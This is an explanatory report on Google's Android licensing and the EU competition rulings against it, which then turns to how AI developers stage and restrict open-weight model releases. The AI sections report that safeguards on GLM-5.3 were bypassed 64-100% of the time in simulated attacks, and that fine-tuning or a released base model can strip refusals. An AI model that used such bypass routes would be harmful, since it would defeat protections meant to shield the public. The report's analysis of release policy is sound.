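Google updates Android on Pixel phones every quarter and used to publish the source code for each update. In January 2026 it cut this to two releases a year, in the second and fourth quarters, according to Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026). Changes that reach Pixel owners in the first or third quarter therefore appear in the public code about three months later. Google said the new schedule simplifies development, spares it from managing several branches and gives those who build on the code a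 more stable and secure version.

Google also said it would keep publishing monthly security patches. This matters to the independent projects because attackers can study a patch to find the weakness in phones that lack it. But the monthly patches had already become smaller. Some months earlier, Google had begun limiting them to fixes for high-risk weaknesses and holding the other fixes for a quarterly patch, according to heise online's *Google halves release cycle for AOSP source code* (2026).

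Opinions differ on how much the new schedule matters. heise online expects it to make timely updates harder for GrapheneOS, LineageOS and CalyxOS, which all build on the public code. Readers of LWN, a news site for Linux developers, argued about it under *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026). One mocked the policy as "Release late, release seldom", a reversal of the open-source motto. Another thought the complaints exaggerated, because Google had published new code about once a year for most of Android's history and had moved to a quarterly schedule less than two years before. The quarterly schedule had not worked well either, since the code for the September 2025 update appeared two months late.

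Licensed makers can see newer Android code in Google's internal branch, which gives them another reason to keep their licence. Outsiders have to wait for the published code, which Google now releases twice a year. That is more often than for much of the 2010s, but Google then updated Android itself only about once a year, so the published code was usually close to what new phones were running. Now Google's own phones can be a full update ahead of anything an independent project can build.

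### Developer verification

Android has always let users install apps from other stores or directly from websites. In August 2025, Google announced that certified phones would normally install these apps only if the developer had registered with Google and verified their identity. The requirement is due to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, with other countries to follow from 2027.

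Google argues that verifying developers helps prevent fraud. Criminals persuade people to install a fake banking app from a link, and when Google blocks one app, they return with another under a new name. Google reported finding over 50 times more malware in apps from the internet than in apps from the Play Store. Verification should make it harder for a banned developer to start again, though it doesn't include checking what an app does.

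F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, objected most strongly. Many of its developers are volunteers, some of whom have good reason to stay anonymous, and F-Droid said it could neither force them to register nor register their apps for them. It warned that the rule could end the project. More broadly, it complained that Google would gain a veto over software that people distribute without using any Google service. Google responded with two concessions in November 2025. Students and hobbyists would get a simpler account for sharing apps with a small number of devices, and experienced users would be able to install unverified apps after a series of warnings.

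The rule applies only to certified devices. Users of GrapheneOS, Amazon's tablets and phones sold in China without Google's services can still install apps from developers Google has never identified. This is unlikely to change a phone maker's decision to accept Google's conditions, since few customers install apps from outside the Play Store and most would immediately miss the Play Store itself.

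## Which of Google's conditions did competition law forbid?

EU competition law forbade three of the conditions that Google attached to its apps. Google could not require phone makers to take Google Search to get the Play Store, or to take Chrome to get those two apps. It also could not stop makers that sold phones with its apps from selling other devices that ran incompatible Android forks. It could still withhold its apps from any phone that failed the compatibility tests.

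These rulings rest on Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. Being dominant is lawful, but a dominant company is barred from imposing some terms that a smaller one could, because its customers have no alternative.

### The case from 2013 to 2026

FairSearch, an association of technology companies, complained to the European Commission about Google's mobile business in March 2013. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2015 and issued its decision on 18 July 2018. It found Google dominant in the markets for licensing mobile operating systems and for Android app stores, both worldwide except China, and in the markets for general web search in the countries of the European Economic Area (EEA). It objected to four conditions and gave Google 90 days to drop them.

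The Commission was mainly concerned about search. Google earned most of its revenue from search advertising, and people were moving from computers to phones. The Commission saw the four conditions as parts of one strategy to keep people searching with Google on their phones.

The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, the largest competition fine ever at the time, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). The Commission took 11% of Google's relevant European sales in 2017, multiplied it by the roughly 7.5 years of the infringement, and added another 11% of those sales as a deterrent. The fine came to about 94% of one year's relevant sales.

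Google challenged the decision in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. In September 2022 the court upheld the Commission's findings on three conditions and annulled its finding on the fourth.

| Google's condition | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To get the Play Store, a maker had to take Google Search | January 2011 to July 2018 | Unlawful |
| To get the Play Store and Google Search, a maker had to take Chrome | August 2012 to July 2018 | Unlawful |
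| To get the Play Store and Google Search, a maker could not sell incompatible forks on any device | January 2011 to July 2018 | Unlawful |
| To get a share of advertising revenue, a maker could not install a rival search service on any device in an agreed range | January 2011 to March 2014 | Finding annulled |

The annulled finding concerned Google's early revenue-sharing agreements. The Commission had tried to show that even a rival as efficient as Google could not have afforded to match the payments. It assumed that such a rival, with its app installed next to Google's, could compete for only 12% of searches, a figure based on what Google's actual rivals had achieved on personal computers. The General Court of the European Union (2022) rejected this assumption, noting that the search engine Seznam had reached up to 26% on computers in the Czech Republic, its home country. The court also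 found three other errors in the calculation and held that the Commission had overstated how much of the market the agreements covered.

The Commission also disclosed the data for this calculation late in the procedure and then refused Google a hearing on it. The General Court annulled the finding because the Commission had not proved it and had breached Google's rights of defence. The court did not declare such payments lawful.

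The General Court annulled one of the four findings but reduced the fine by only 5%, to €4.125 billion. It calculated the new amount by its own method, giving particular weight to the period from August 2012 to March 2014, when all four conditions applied. It still considered the revenue-sharing agreements as background, because they had made the other conditions more effective.

Google appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which dismissed the appeal on 2 July 2026 and left the fine at €4.125 billion.

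### The limit on anti-fragmentation agreements

The third condition came from the anti-fragmentation agreement (AFA), which covered all of a maker's Android devices. The Commission accepted that Google could set compatibility requirements for devices carrying its apps. But the Court of Justice of the European Union described the abuse as forbidding the same makers to sell devices that ran incompatible Android forks and had none of those apps.

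In the earlier example of three phones from one maker, Google could lawfully require the first phone, which had the Play Store, to pass every test. But it could not lawfully use the maker's need for the Play Store on that phone to stop the maker from selling the third phone, which ran an incompatible fork of Android.

Google did not deny using the agreements in this way. It told the General Court that it had chosen from the start to deal only with companies that would not put Android at risk, and that this meant limiting incompatible forks. It had signed AFAs or similar agreements with about a hundred companies, including the 30 largest makers of smart mobile devices. It sometimes bought phones from network operators and ran the compatibility tests itself. The Commission also listed seven occasions when Google had reminded makers of their obligations or pressed developers not to write apps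 for forks. Google said it had been dealing with faulty hardware, but its emails from the time showed that it wanted to stop the forks.

One of those forks was Aliyun, which Alibaba planned to launch in China and then elsewhere, including Europe. Several makers told the Commission that Google had asked them to suspend talks with Alibaba. Google blamed Aliyun's failure on defective hardware and poor quality. The General Court held that these could not be the only explanation, given Google's requests to the makers.

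The agreements did not ban rival search engines, so Google argued that they could not have protected its search business. But Google did not license its search app for incompatible forks, so a rival could have been the only search service on such a phone. Seznam tried to persuade makers to sell forks with its own search engine, but failed because those makers had signed AFAs.

Google also complained that the Commission had never said which compatibility rules harmed competition. It argued that makers could still compete on price, quality and new features as long as their phones met a minimum standard. The General Court replied that the issue was Google's use of the rules to deny forks a market, not the content of the rules. Applying the whole Compatibility Definition Document to phones without Google's apps would therefore still have been an abuse even if every rule in it were technically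 sound.

The Commission accepted that Google owned its closed programming interfaces and did not require it to give them to makers of forks. The General Court said that a dominant company does not commit an abuse merely by exercising its intellectual property rights, although it may not use them to strengthen and abuse its dominance. The court treated the interfaces as background that made the anti-fragmentation agreement (AFA) more harmful.

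Google's best argument about causation was that if makers needed the interfaces, and Google could lawfully keep them for compatible phones, makers would have avoided forks even without the AFA. Google said the Commission should have examined that scenario. Kokott disagreed in her advisory opinion to the Court of Justice, *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2025). She considered it enough that the agreements had contributed to the exclusion, even if they were not its only cause. The Court likewise held that the Commission may prove a causal link with various kinds of evidence and need not reconstruct a market without the conduct.

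The judgments therefore establish that Google blocked a route to market for forks, but not that forks would have succeeded if Google had left it open.

### Google's four justifications

A dominant company can defend conduct that would otherwise be an abuse if it proves that the conduct was objectively necessary. It can also defend the conduct by proving that it produced efficiency gains that outweighed the harm to competition and consumers, that those gains required the conduct, and that effective competition survived. Google offered four justifications for the AFAs, and the General Court rejected all of them.

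**Compatibility.** Google cited Symbian to argue that incompatible forks could destroy Android. Makers would not prevent this on their own, because each could benefit from a common platform without paying to make its own phones fully compatible. The General Court answered that the Commission had already allowed compatibility rules for phones with the Play Store and Google Search, so those phones' need for compatibility could not justify a ban on incompatible phones without those apps. The court also did not accept that forks threatened Android's survival, given how powerful Android had become.

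On appeal, Google objected that Android had grown while the agreements were in force, so its growth could not show that they were unnecessary. The objection is reasonable, and the courts did not refute it with evidence of their own. Kokott answered that Google had the burden of proving that Android needed the agreements, and that examples of other open systems that had failed did not prove this. The General Court expressly left open whether fragmentation would have harmed or helped the industry.

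Google feared that its reputation would suffer if customers blamed it for faults in phones running incompatible forks. The General Court thought Google could deal with this by controlling the use of its names.

Google said that competitors should not free-ride on technology it had paid to develop. The General Court said this possibility was inherent in Google's choice to publish the source code. Google objected that it had made no such choice, because it had published Android with agreements designed to limit the risks of openness. But the open-source licence let anyone, including competitors, use the code, and Google wanted to take back part of that permission through contracts for different products. Kokott accepted that a company may profit from the services it develops, but not that this entitles it to keep all competitors off the market.

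Google asked the General Court to weigh the harm to forks against the advantages of a common platform for developers, phone makers and users. The court saw no need to do so, because those advantages came from compatibility among phones inside Google's programme and Google had not shown that they depended on keeping other phones off the market.

The compatibility and ecosystem arguments both failed largely because Google already had a narrower rule, accepted by the Commission, that let it test every phone carrying its apps. To justify going further, Google needed evidence that incompatible phones without its apps would harm the phones that had them.

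### The name as a less restrictive means

The Commission had suggested that Google could protect its reputation without banning forks by registering trade marks that reserved the name "Android" for compatible devices. Makers could then sell incompatible forks, but only under other names.

Google replied that this would not prevent confusion. Gigaset and HMD, two phone makers that supported Google in the case, agreed that it would not be enough.

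The General Court found that Google had given no detailed evidence for this claim, so it could not conclude that banning the names "Google" and "Android" from incompatible phones would be ineffective. It considered that such measures would certainly have restricted competition less than the AFAs, so the AFAs went further than was needed to protect Google's reputation.

Withholding the Android name restricts a competitor less than the AFA does. A maker without the name can still build a fork, advertise it under another brand and persuade developers to support it, while a maker bound by the AFA cannot sell it at all. But a trade mark only shows customers which phones Google has approved. It does not make apps work on other phones, and a customer who has trouble with an app on a fork may still complain to the app's developer.

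Google raised the point again before the Court of Justice, arguing that the General Court had distorted its evidence about trade marks. The Court of Justice rejected Google's whole ground of appeal on justifications as inadmissible. It hears appeals only on points of law and can reconsider facts only if the lower court has plainly distorted the evidence, and Google had not shown any distortion.

Google's ground of appeal on its justifications was inadmissible, so the Court of Justice did not decide whether reserving the names would have worked or whether the AFAs were necessary. The General Court's assessment stands, but the higher court did not endorse its merits. *Google Android* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union that does not bind the Court, is easy to misread on this point because it states that the General Court "was entitled to reject" Google's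 justifications without mentioning that the ground was inadmissible.

The General Court's reasoning also depends on the evidence in this case. Google had the burden of proof and offered little evidence of the weaknesses of trade marks. Another company with evidence of actual confusion or damage could still try to show that a trade mark was not enough to protect its product.

### Google's European licences after 2018

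According to Skadden's *EU Fines Google €4.34 billion for Alleged Abuse of Dominant Position* (2018), the Commission imposed no detailed remedies and accepted that Google could run a reasonable, fair and objective system to make sure devices with its apps worked correctly. Google itself had to design licences that kept such a system without the forbidden conditions.

Google announced new licensing terms in *Complying with the EC's Android decision* in October 2018, while its first appeal was pending. The terms allowed device makers that licensed Google's apps to also sell devices running Android forks in the EEA, and to license the Play Store without Search or Chrome. Google would also pay makers to place Search and Chrome on phones, without requiring them to exclude competing apps. According to AppleInsider, the new terms applied to phones and tablets launched in the EEA from 29 October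 2018.

Hiroshi Lockheimer, the Google executive in charge of Android, said Search and Chrome had helped pay for Android's development and free distribution. If makers could leave those apps out, Google needed another source of income, so it introduced the new licence fee. Google made a similar argument in court to defend tying the apps to the Play Store. The General Court rejected this argument because Google had not shown that it needed the tie to recover what it spent on Android.

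The size of the fee was uncertain at first. Fortune (2018) pointed out that a high fee could hurt Google, because makers were now free to sell other versions of Android. In practice, Google's placement payments have offset the fee for the largest makers in Britain.

The right to sell forks has had little effect. Qwant, a French search engine that supported the Commission, told the General Court that forks had become competitive since the decision and named the phone maker Fairphone as an example. But the British regulator later found that forks other than Amazon's had negligible shares, which suggests that such examples remained small.

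Google also has obligations under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital platforms whether or not anyone proves a particular abuse. The European Commission designated Android, Google Play, Google Search and Chrome under this law in September 2023.

### Rulings in Korea and the United States

South Korea's competition regulator, the Korea Fair Trade Commission, reached a similar conclusion about forks in September 2021 and announced that it would fine Google about 207 billion won for blocking customised versions of Android. Business Standard's *South Korea fines Google $177 mn for blocking Android customisation* reports that Google said it would appeal and argued that the ruling ignored the benefits of compatibility.

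Korea's regulator found that Google had prohibited makers from producing devices with forks since 2011. The Asia Business Daily's *Law, Suspension of Fair Trade Commission's Corrective Order Effect on Google* reported that makers had to sign an AFA to get a licence for either the Play Store, as in the EU case, or early access to the latest version of Android. The regulator therefore objected to Google's use of early access to the code as well as its use of the closed apps. This matters more now that Google develops Android in an internal branch open only to licensed makers, although the Korean ruling did not concern that later change.

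For part of 2022, a court suspended the regulator's order to change the contracts, but it left the fine, by then 224.93 billion won, in force. On 24 January 2024 the Seoul High Court rejected Google's suit against both the order and the fine, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google loses lawsuit to cancel 200 billion KRW Fair Trade Commission fine*. That is the latest reported ruling in the case.

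Google did better in a separate Korean case about games. The regulator had found that Google offered promotion in the Play Store and help with overseas expansion to developers that launched their games there exclusively, or before launching them on One Store, a Korean rival. On 3 September 2026 the Seoul High Court agreed that this was unlawful but cancelled the entire fine of 42.1 billion won. The judges held that the regulator had counted too much of Google's revenue when calculating the fine (Lee, 2026, *Google wins partial victory as South Korean court annuls Play Store fine*). The case did not involve forks, but the conduct was of the same kind, because Google used something developers needed from the Play Store to keep them from dealing with a competitor.

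In 2025, an American court barred Google from requiring phone makers to install Search, Chrome or its AI products as a condition of getting the Play Store. The judgment resembles the EU's rulings on tying, but it is less useful as a precedent for forks because it concerns which apps a maker must install on a phone with the Play Store.

### What a dominant owner of an open layer may do

Google argued that the General Court had left dominant companies only two choices, to keep a system closed or to open it completely. Kokott rejected this because, in her view, such a company may still run a "managed open-source model" if its restrictions are proportionate and justified. She gave the compatibility rules for phones with Google's apps as an example.

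A dominant company can therefore publish one layer and keep another closed. It can set fair tests for products that include the closed layer and reserve its name for products that pass. Unless it can prove a justification, it may not use the closed layer to control what its customers do with the open one in other products. It also risks an infringement if it makes customers who need one product take a second they do not want.

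The 2026 judgment makes such infringements easier to prove. *Google Android, the Final Chapter* (Batchelor, Terra and Leshev, 2026) explains that the Commission must show that the conduct departs from normal competition on quality and price, and that it is capable of excluding competitors. The Commission does not have to prove that any competitor actually disappeared. It also does not always have to show that the conduct could exclude an equally efficient rival, particularly in markets where a large existing platform makes entry by such a rival practically impossible. Courts may also consider a company's lawful agreements when they assess the effect of an unlawful one, as they did with Google's revenue sharing.

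These restrictions apply only to companies that are dominant in a relevant market. The General Court described dominance as the ability to act, to an appreciable extent, independently of competitors, customers and consumers. The AFA was effective because Google was dominant in app stores and search, so device makers could not replace the products Google would have withheld.

An AI developer might similarly let customers use its hosted model only if they agreed not to run altered copies of its downloadable one. Article 102 could prohibit this term only if the developer was dominant in the market for hosted models or in another market that gave it power over those customers. If customers could easily switch to a competitor's service, the term would not be an abuse of dominance. Article 101, which covers agreements that restrict competition, could still apply.

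A developer's legal position can also change as it grows. Google had used anti-fragmentation agreements since Android began, but the Commission dated the abuse only from 1 January 2011, when it considered Google to have become dominant in app stores and search.

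## How do AI developers release models in layers today?

Android's layers are separate pieces of software, so Google can publish the operating system and keep the Play Store closed. An AI model is harder to divide because its abilities and its refusals are in the same file of weights, so developers who want some control over an open release use other methods. Some sell the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Some publish their smaller models and keep the strongest private. Others give different users versions that refuse different requests. One company may do several of these at once, and its stated reasons are sometimes open to doubt.

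### Layering by time: GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was too good at hacking to publish at once. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, dates the open-weight release of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, to 16 June, only two months earlier.

Both models share the same base, and Z.ai changed only the later training, which included practice at finding flaws in software. *GLM-5.3*, the model card published with the weights, states that cyber capability developed faster than the company expected. On CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known flaws, the score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, it more than doubled, from 24.4% to 54.4%. GLM-5.3 was then level with the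 best American models at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

Accounts differ on who could use the model during the two weeks. On launch day, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reported that the model was available only through Z.ai's coding subscription, with the API to follow soon. Subscriptions cost $18 to $168 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so almost anyone could try it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, followed by broader access and the API, and then the release of the weights. Z.ai co-wrote that framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Both accounts could be true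 if subscribers and partners had different versions of the service. eWeek reported that Z.ai was keeping sensitive exploit features for vetted partners under a trusted access programme.

Z.ai published much more about the flaws the model could find than about how well its safeguards worked. Researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, tried the model on real software, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects in a public ledger, which it released with the announcement, so the work behind the ledger must have been done before the two weeks began.

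Z.ai promised to use the two weeks to complete its safety evaluations and strengthen the model's security. The model card gives scores on sixteen benchmarks of ability but none on how often the model refuses harmful requests, so outsiders cannot tell from it what the evaluations found or whether Z.ai changed the weights as a result. The card's cyber scores are the same as those announced on 14 August, so either the extra work did not reduce the model's hacking ability or Z.ai did not measure it again.

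Z.ai described its safeguards in general terms. It had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the training to refuse comes with the download. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

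The weights appeared on schedule or slightly early. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates them to 28 August, and noze's *GLM-5.3* dates them to 25 August. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, before the larger model's weights. Flash has 321 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, compared with 753 billion for the full model. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times.

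Flash, like GLM-5.2, has the MIT licence, a short open-source licence that permits almost any use. The full model has a new licence, which noze describes as the MIT text with one added condition for companies that sell access to the model and whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months. These companies must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies are exempt if they build the model into their own product or only pass requests on to another host.

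The threshold is 500 times the one in the Kimi K3 licence, so the condition affects only the largest cloud companies. These companies could bring the model to the most users, but they also have their own security departments. A small host with no safeguards needs no review, which makes the condition a weak protection against misuse.

### What the two weeks were for

Z.ai gave safety as its reason for the delay. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly given that reason for delaying open weights before. He is well placed to know, but he is not disinterested, since Concordia later wrote the framework with Z.ai. If he is right, the announcement improved Z.ai's reputation regardless of what the tests found.

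The delay also had commercial value, because for two weeks only Z.ai could sell access to its best model. Once the weights were out, any inference provider below the revenue threshold could offer the model too. Z.ai needed the income. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence said at the time that the company was on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing". There is no evidence that revenue was the deciding reason for the delay, but without published safety results, outsiders cannot easily tell a delay for testing from a period of exclusive sales.

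Anthropic tested the result a month later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in this comparison. It can also surround Claude with filters, which people running a downloaded model can remove, so some of the gap may come from hosting rather than better training. Even so, success rates that high suggest that two weeks of work had not made the refusals hard to get around.

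People also disagree about whether the model was dangerous enough to justify a delay, or too dangerous to publish at all. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the announcement that open-weight models with such skills would probably speed up attacks considerably. OpenAI sells closed models, so it too has a commercial interest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites an earlier case in response. American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July and found that it never ran code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. That is reassuring about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 scored higher on the same benchmark, at 54.4% against 32.2%.

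Moonshot AI later followed a similar schedule with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launching the model on 23 October 2026 and publishing the weights on 4 November. It had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data.

### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

OpenAI established the practice in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued text with unusual fluency. On 14 February OpenAI described the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only the smallest, which had 124 million. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam.

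OpenAI then released the remaining models in order of size: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. The release was therefore layered by both time and size. Each step put a somewhat stronger model into public use while OpenAI and selected partners studied the next one.

OpenAI published much of what it learned, notably in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found a reason not to release it, which was that extremist groups could fine-tune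 GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, and published it with the final weights. It reported no strong evidence of misuse up to that point.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity and of making the model harder for academics to study. The absence of observed misuse could mean either that the danger was small or that people who wanted to misuse the model did not yet have the strongest version. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they estimated anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 in computing. After that, OpenAI kept very little from a determined user by withholding the original.

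The Cornell survey is an example of testing that could change a release decision. OpenAI could compare the unreleased model with a public one, had a measurement relevant to the harm it feared, and said how the result affected its choice. Z.ai could have done the same in 2026 by comparing how often GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 refused to build attacks, although it had only two weeks, while OpenAI had nearly nine months.

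### Layering by size and strength: Alibaba and Meta

Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but often keeps the strongest, labeled "Max", on its own servers. In September 2024 it released Qwen2.5 as downloads in seven sizes, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Max followed in January 2025 as a hosted service only. In April 2025 Alibaba published the whole Qwen3 family under the Apache License, with models of up to 235 billion parameters, and in September it launched the larger Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights.

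Alibaba changed course twice in 2026. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) lists Qwen 3.8 Max among the powerful open-weight models of recent months, so Alibaba had released the weights of a model at a level it used to keep closed. But in November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and claimed that it rivalled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

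A company that built a product on Qwen 3.8 Max keeps its copy but has no assurance that it will ever get the next version. A launch without weights doesn't prove that Alibaba has permanently stopped releasing weights for the line. GLM-5.3 also launched without public weights, but Z.ai had named a date for releasing them, so outsiders knew it was a delay.

Companies follow this pattern mainly for commercial reasons. Small models are cheap to run, so publishing them attracts software developers who may later pay for the company's hosted model. Alibaba can also earn money from its open models because many customers run them on its cloud. Giving away the largest models brings less of this benefit, since few people can run them at home. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware requirement brutal. Those who can run such a model are often other cloud companies,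 which would compete with the model's developer for customers.

Meta, by contrast, published its strongest model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in July 2024. Mark Zuckerberg argued then that openness did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. In April 2025, Meta published two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, but held back a much larger one, Behemoth, which it had used to help train them and described as still in training.

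In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. By the following summer Meta appeared to have abandoned open models altogether. It then reversed course, and in August 2026 Nolan reported on its new open-weight models. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* expected Meta to lead the American effort with a model called Muse Spark.

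Competition explains this sequence more plausibly than safety alone. Chinese companies had taken over Llama's lead in open weights, and Meta had an incentive to win back its influence over outside developers. Models also became more capable between 2025 and 2026, which should have made a company worried mainly about danger more reluctant to publish them. The safety concern may still have been sincere, and may still determine which models Meta withholds.

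### Base models and safety-tuned variants

Developers also differ in whether they release a base model, which lets users avoid the safety training. Meta published base models alongside the safety-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and both open Llama 4 models. Google does the same with Gemma, its family of small open models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did so with DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI published only tuned versions of gpt-oss in August 2025.

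Some companies have released base versions of some models but not others. Alibaba released them for most sizes of Qwen3 but not for the two largest. Z.ai published the base model of GLM-4.5 in July 2025, but noze lists no base model among the GLM-5.3 files, only the full model in two numerical formats and Flash.

A base model is useful to researchers who study what later training adds, and to companies that want to train their own assistant without undoing another developer's choices. It is useful to competitors for the same reason. Developers rarely explain why they withhold a base model, so outsiders can't tell whether they do it to protect the public or to stay ahead of competitors.

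The safety argument for withholding the base model is weaker than it looks, partly because fine-tuning can remove refusals from a tuned variant. Another reason is that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its additional hacking skill came from later training. The tuned variant therefore learned both to attack software and to refuse some requests to do so. Publishing only that variant withholds the base model but releases the more capable one.

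### Safety classifiers as a separate download

A developer can also publish safeguards as separate models. A safety classifier checks whether a user's request or a model's answer breaks a rule. Meta released an early one, Llama Guard, in December 2023, and Google released ShieldGemma in 2024.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, is more flexible. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning its two gpt-oss models, and published it in the same two sizes under the Apache License. Most classifiers learn a fixed set of rules from labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes the rules in ordinary language and submits them with the text to be judged. The model reasons about whether the text breaks the rules and returns a verdict with an explanation. A games forum could ban discussion of cheating, for example, and change the rule the next day without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledged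 that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

These classifiers help companies that want to control what their own users do. An inference provider can run one alongside an open-weight model and recover part of the protection that a hosted service would have. They offer no protection when someone runs the model privately without one. Publishing a classifier therefore improves a developer's reputation for safety and makes responsible hosting cheaper, but doesn't make the weights safer.

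### Fable and Mythos: one model under two access regimes

Anthropic varies the safeguards without publishing any weights. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, to give them a head start before attackers got similar models. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

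By November Anthropic had turned the restriction into a standing arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Access thus depends on who the customer is, and Anthropic can still withdraw it, as with any hosted service.

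For two weeks in August, Z.ai used a similar arrangement for GLM-5.3, offering subscribers a restricted service and giving vetted partners more access. The distinction ended when Z.ai published the weights, because it could no longer choose who got the unrestricted abilities.

Anthropic says it separates the two for safety, and the separation also lets it sell a model it might otherwise have to keep from most customers. This hurts defenders who are not on the approved list when they need help. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. It said the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. An application process can reduce this problem, but only for organisations that apply before an emergency or get a quick answer during one.

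The table sets out the main cases. "Delay" means the time between a model's announcement and the publication of its weights.

| Release | Open to anyone as a download | What the developer kept | Licence for the download | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | All four sizes by November 2019 | The larger sizes, temporarily | Modified MIT | None for the smallest; nearly nine months for the largest |
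| Qwen3 (April 2025) | All sizes up to 235 billion parameters | Base models of the two largest | Apache | None |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Scout and Maverick, base and tuned | Behemoth | Meta's own, with restrictions | None |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Tuned variants in two sizes | Base models | Apache | None |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025) | Safety classifiers in two sizes | OpenAI's internal safety systems | Apache | None |
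| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The full tuned model | The base model; screening and monitoring in Z.ai's service | MIT text plus a security review for the largest hosts | Up to two weeks |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Nothing | The weights; Mythos access for approved organisations only | None | No release planned |
| Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Nothing at launch | The weights | None | No date at launch |

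## Can a name or a certificate govern copies of a model?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still set conditions for the companies that host it, through the licence, the model's name, or a test that hosts must pass. These tools can influence a company that sells access to the model, because it needs customers and often wants the developer's help, but they have almost no effect on someone who runs a copy privately. Moonshot AI has combined all three for its Kimi models, in an arrangement that resembles parts of Android's.

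### The Kimi K3 licence

The licence that Moonshot AI attached to Kimi K3 in July 2026 opens with a grant modelled on the MIT licence, followed by five clauses. Under the grant, anyone who obtains a copy of the weights, code or documentation may use, change, publish and sell it free of charge. The grant also expressly allows fine-tuning.

Clause 1 of the K3 licence requires users to keep the copyright and permission notices with every copy and to obey applicable law. Unlike Meta's Llama licences, the K3 licence has no list of forbidden uses, so the duty to obey the law is its only rule about what people do with the model.

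Clause 2 concerns "Model as a Service", which means giving others access to a language model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and the whole group's revenue from all sources exceeds $20 million in any twelve months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. A supermarket chain with a tiny hosting subsidiary would therefore need an agreement even to put K3 in its own shopping app.

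Clause 3 requires products to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently on screen if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Unlike the revenue figure in clause 2, this one is for a single product in a single month, equivalent to $240 million a year.

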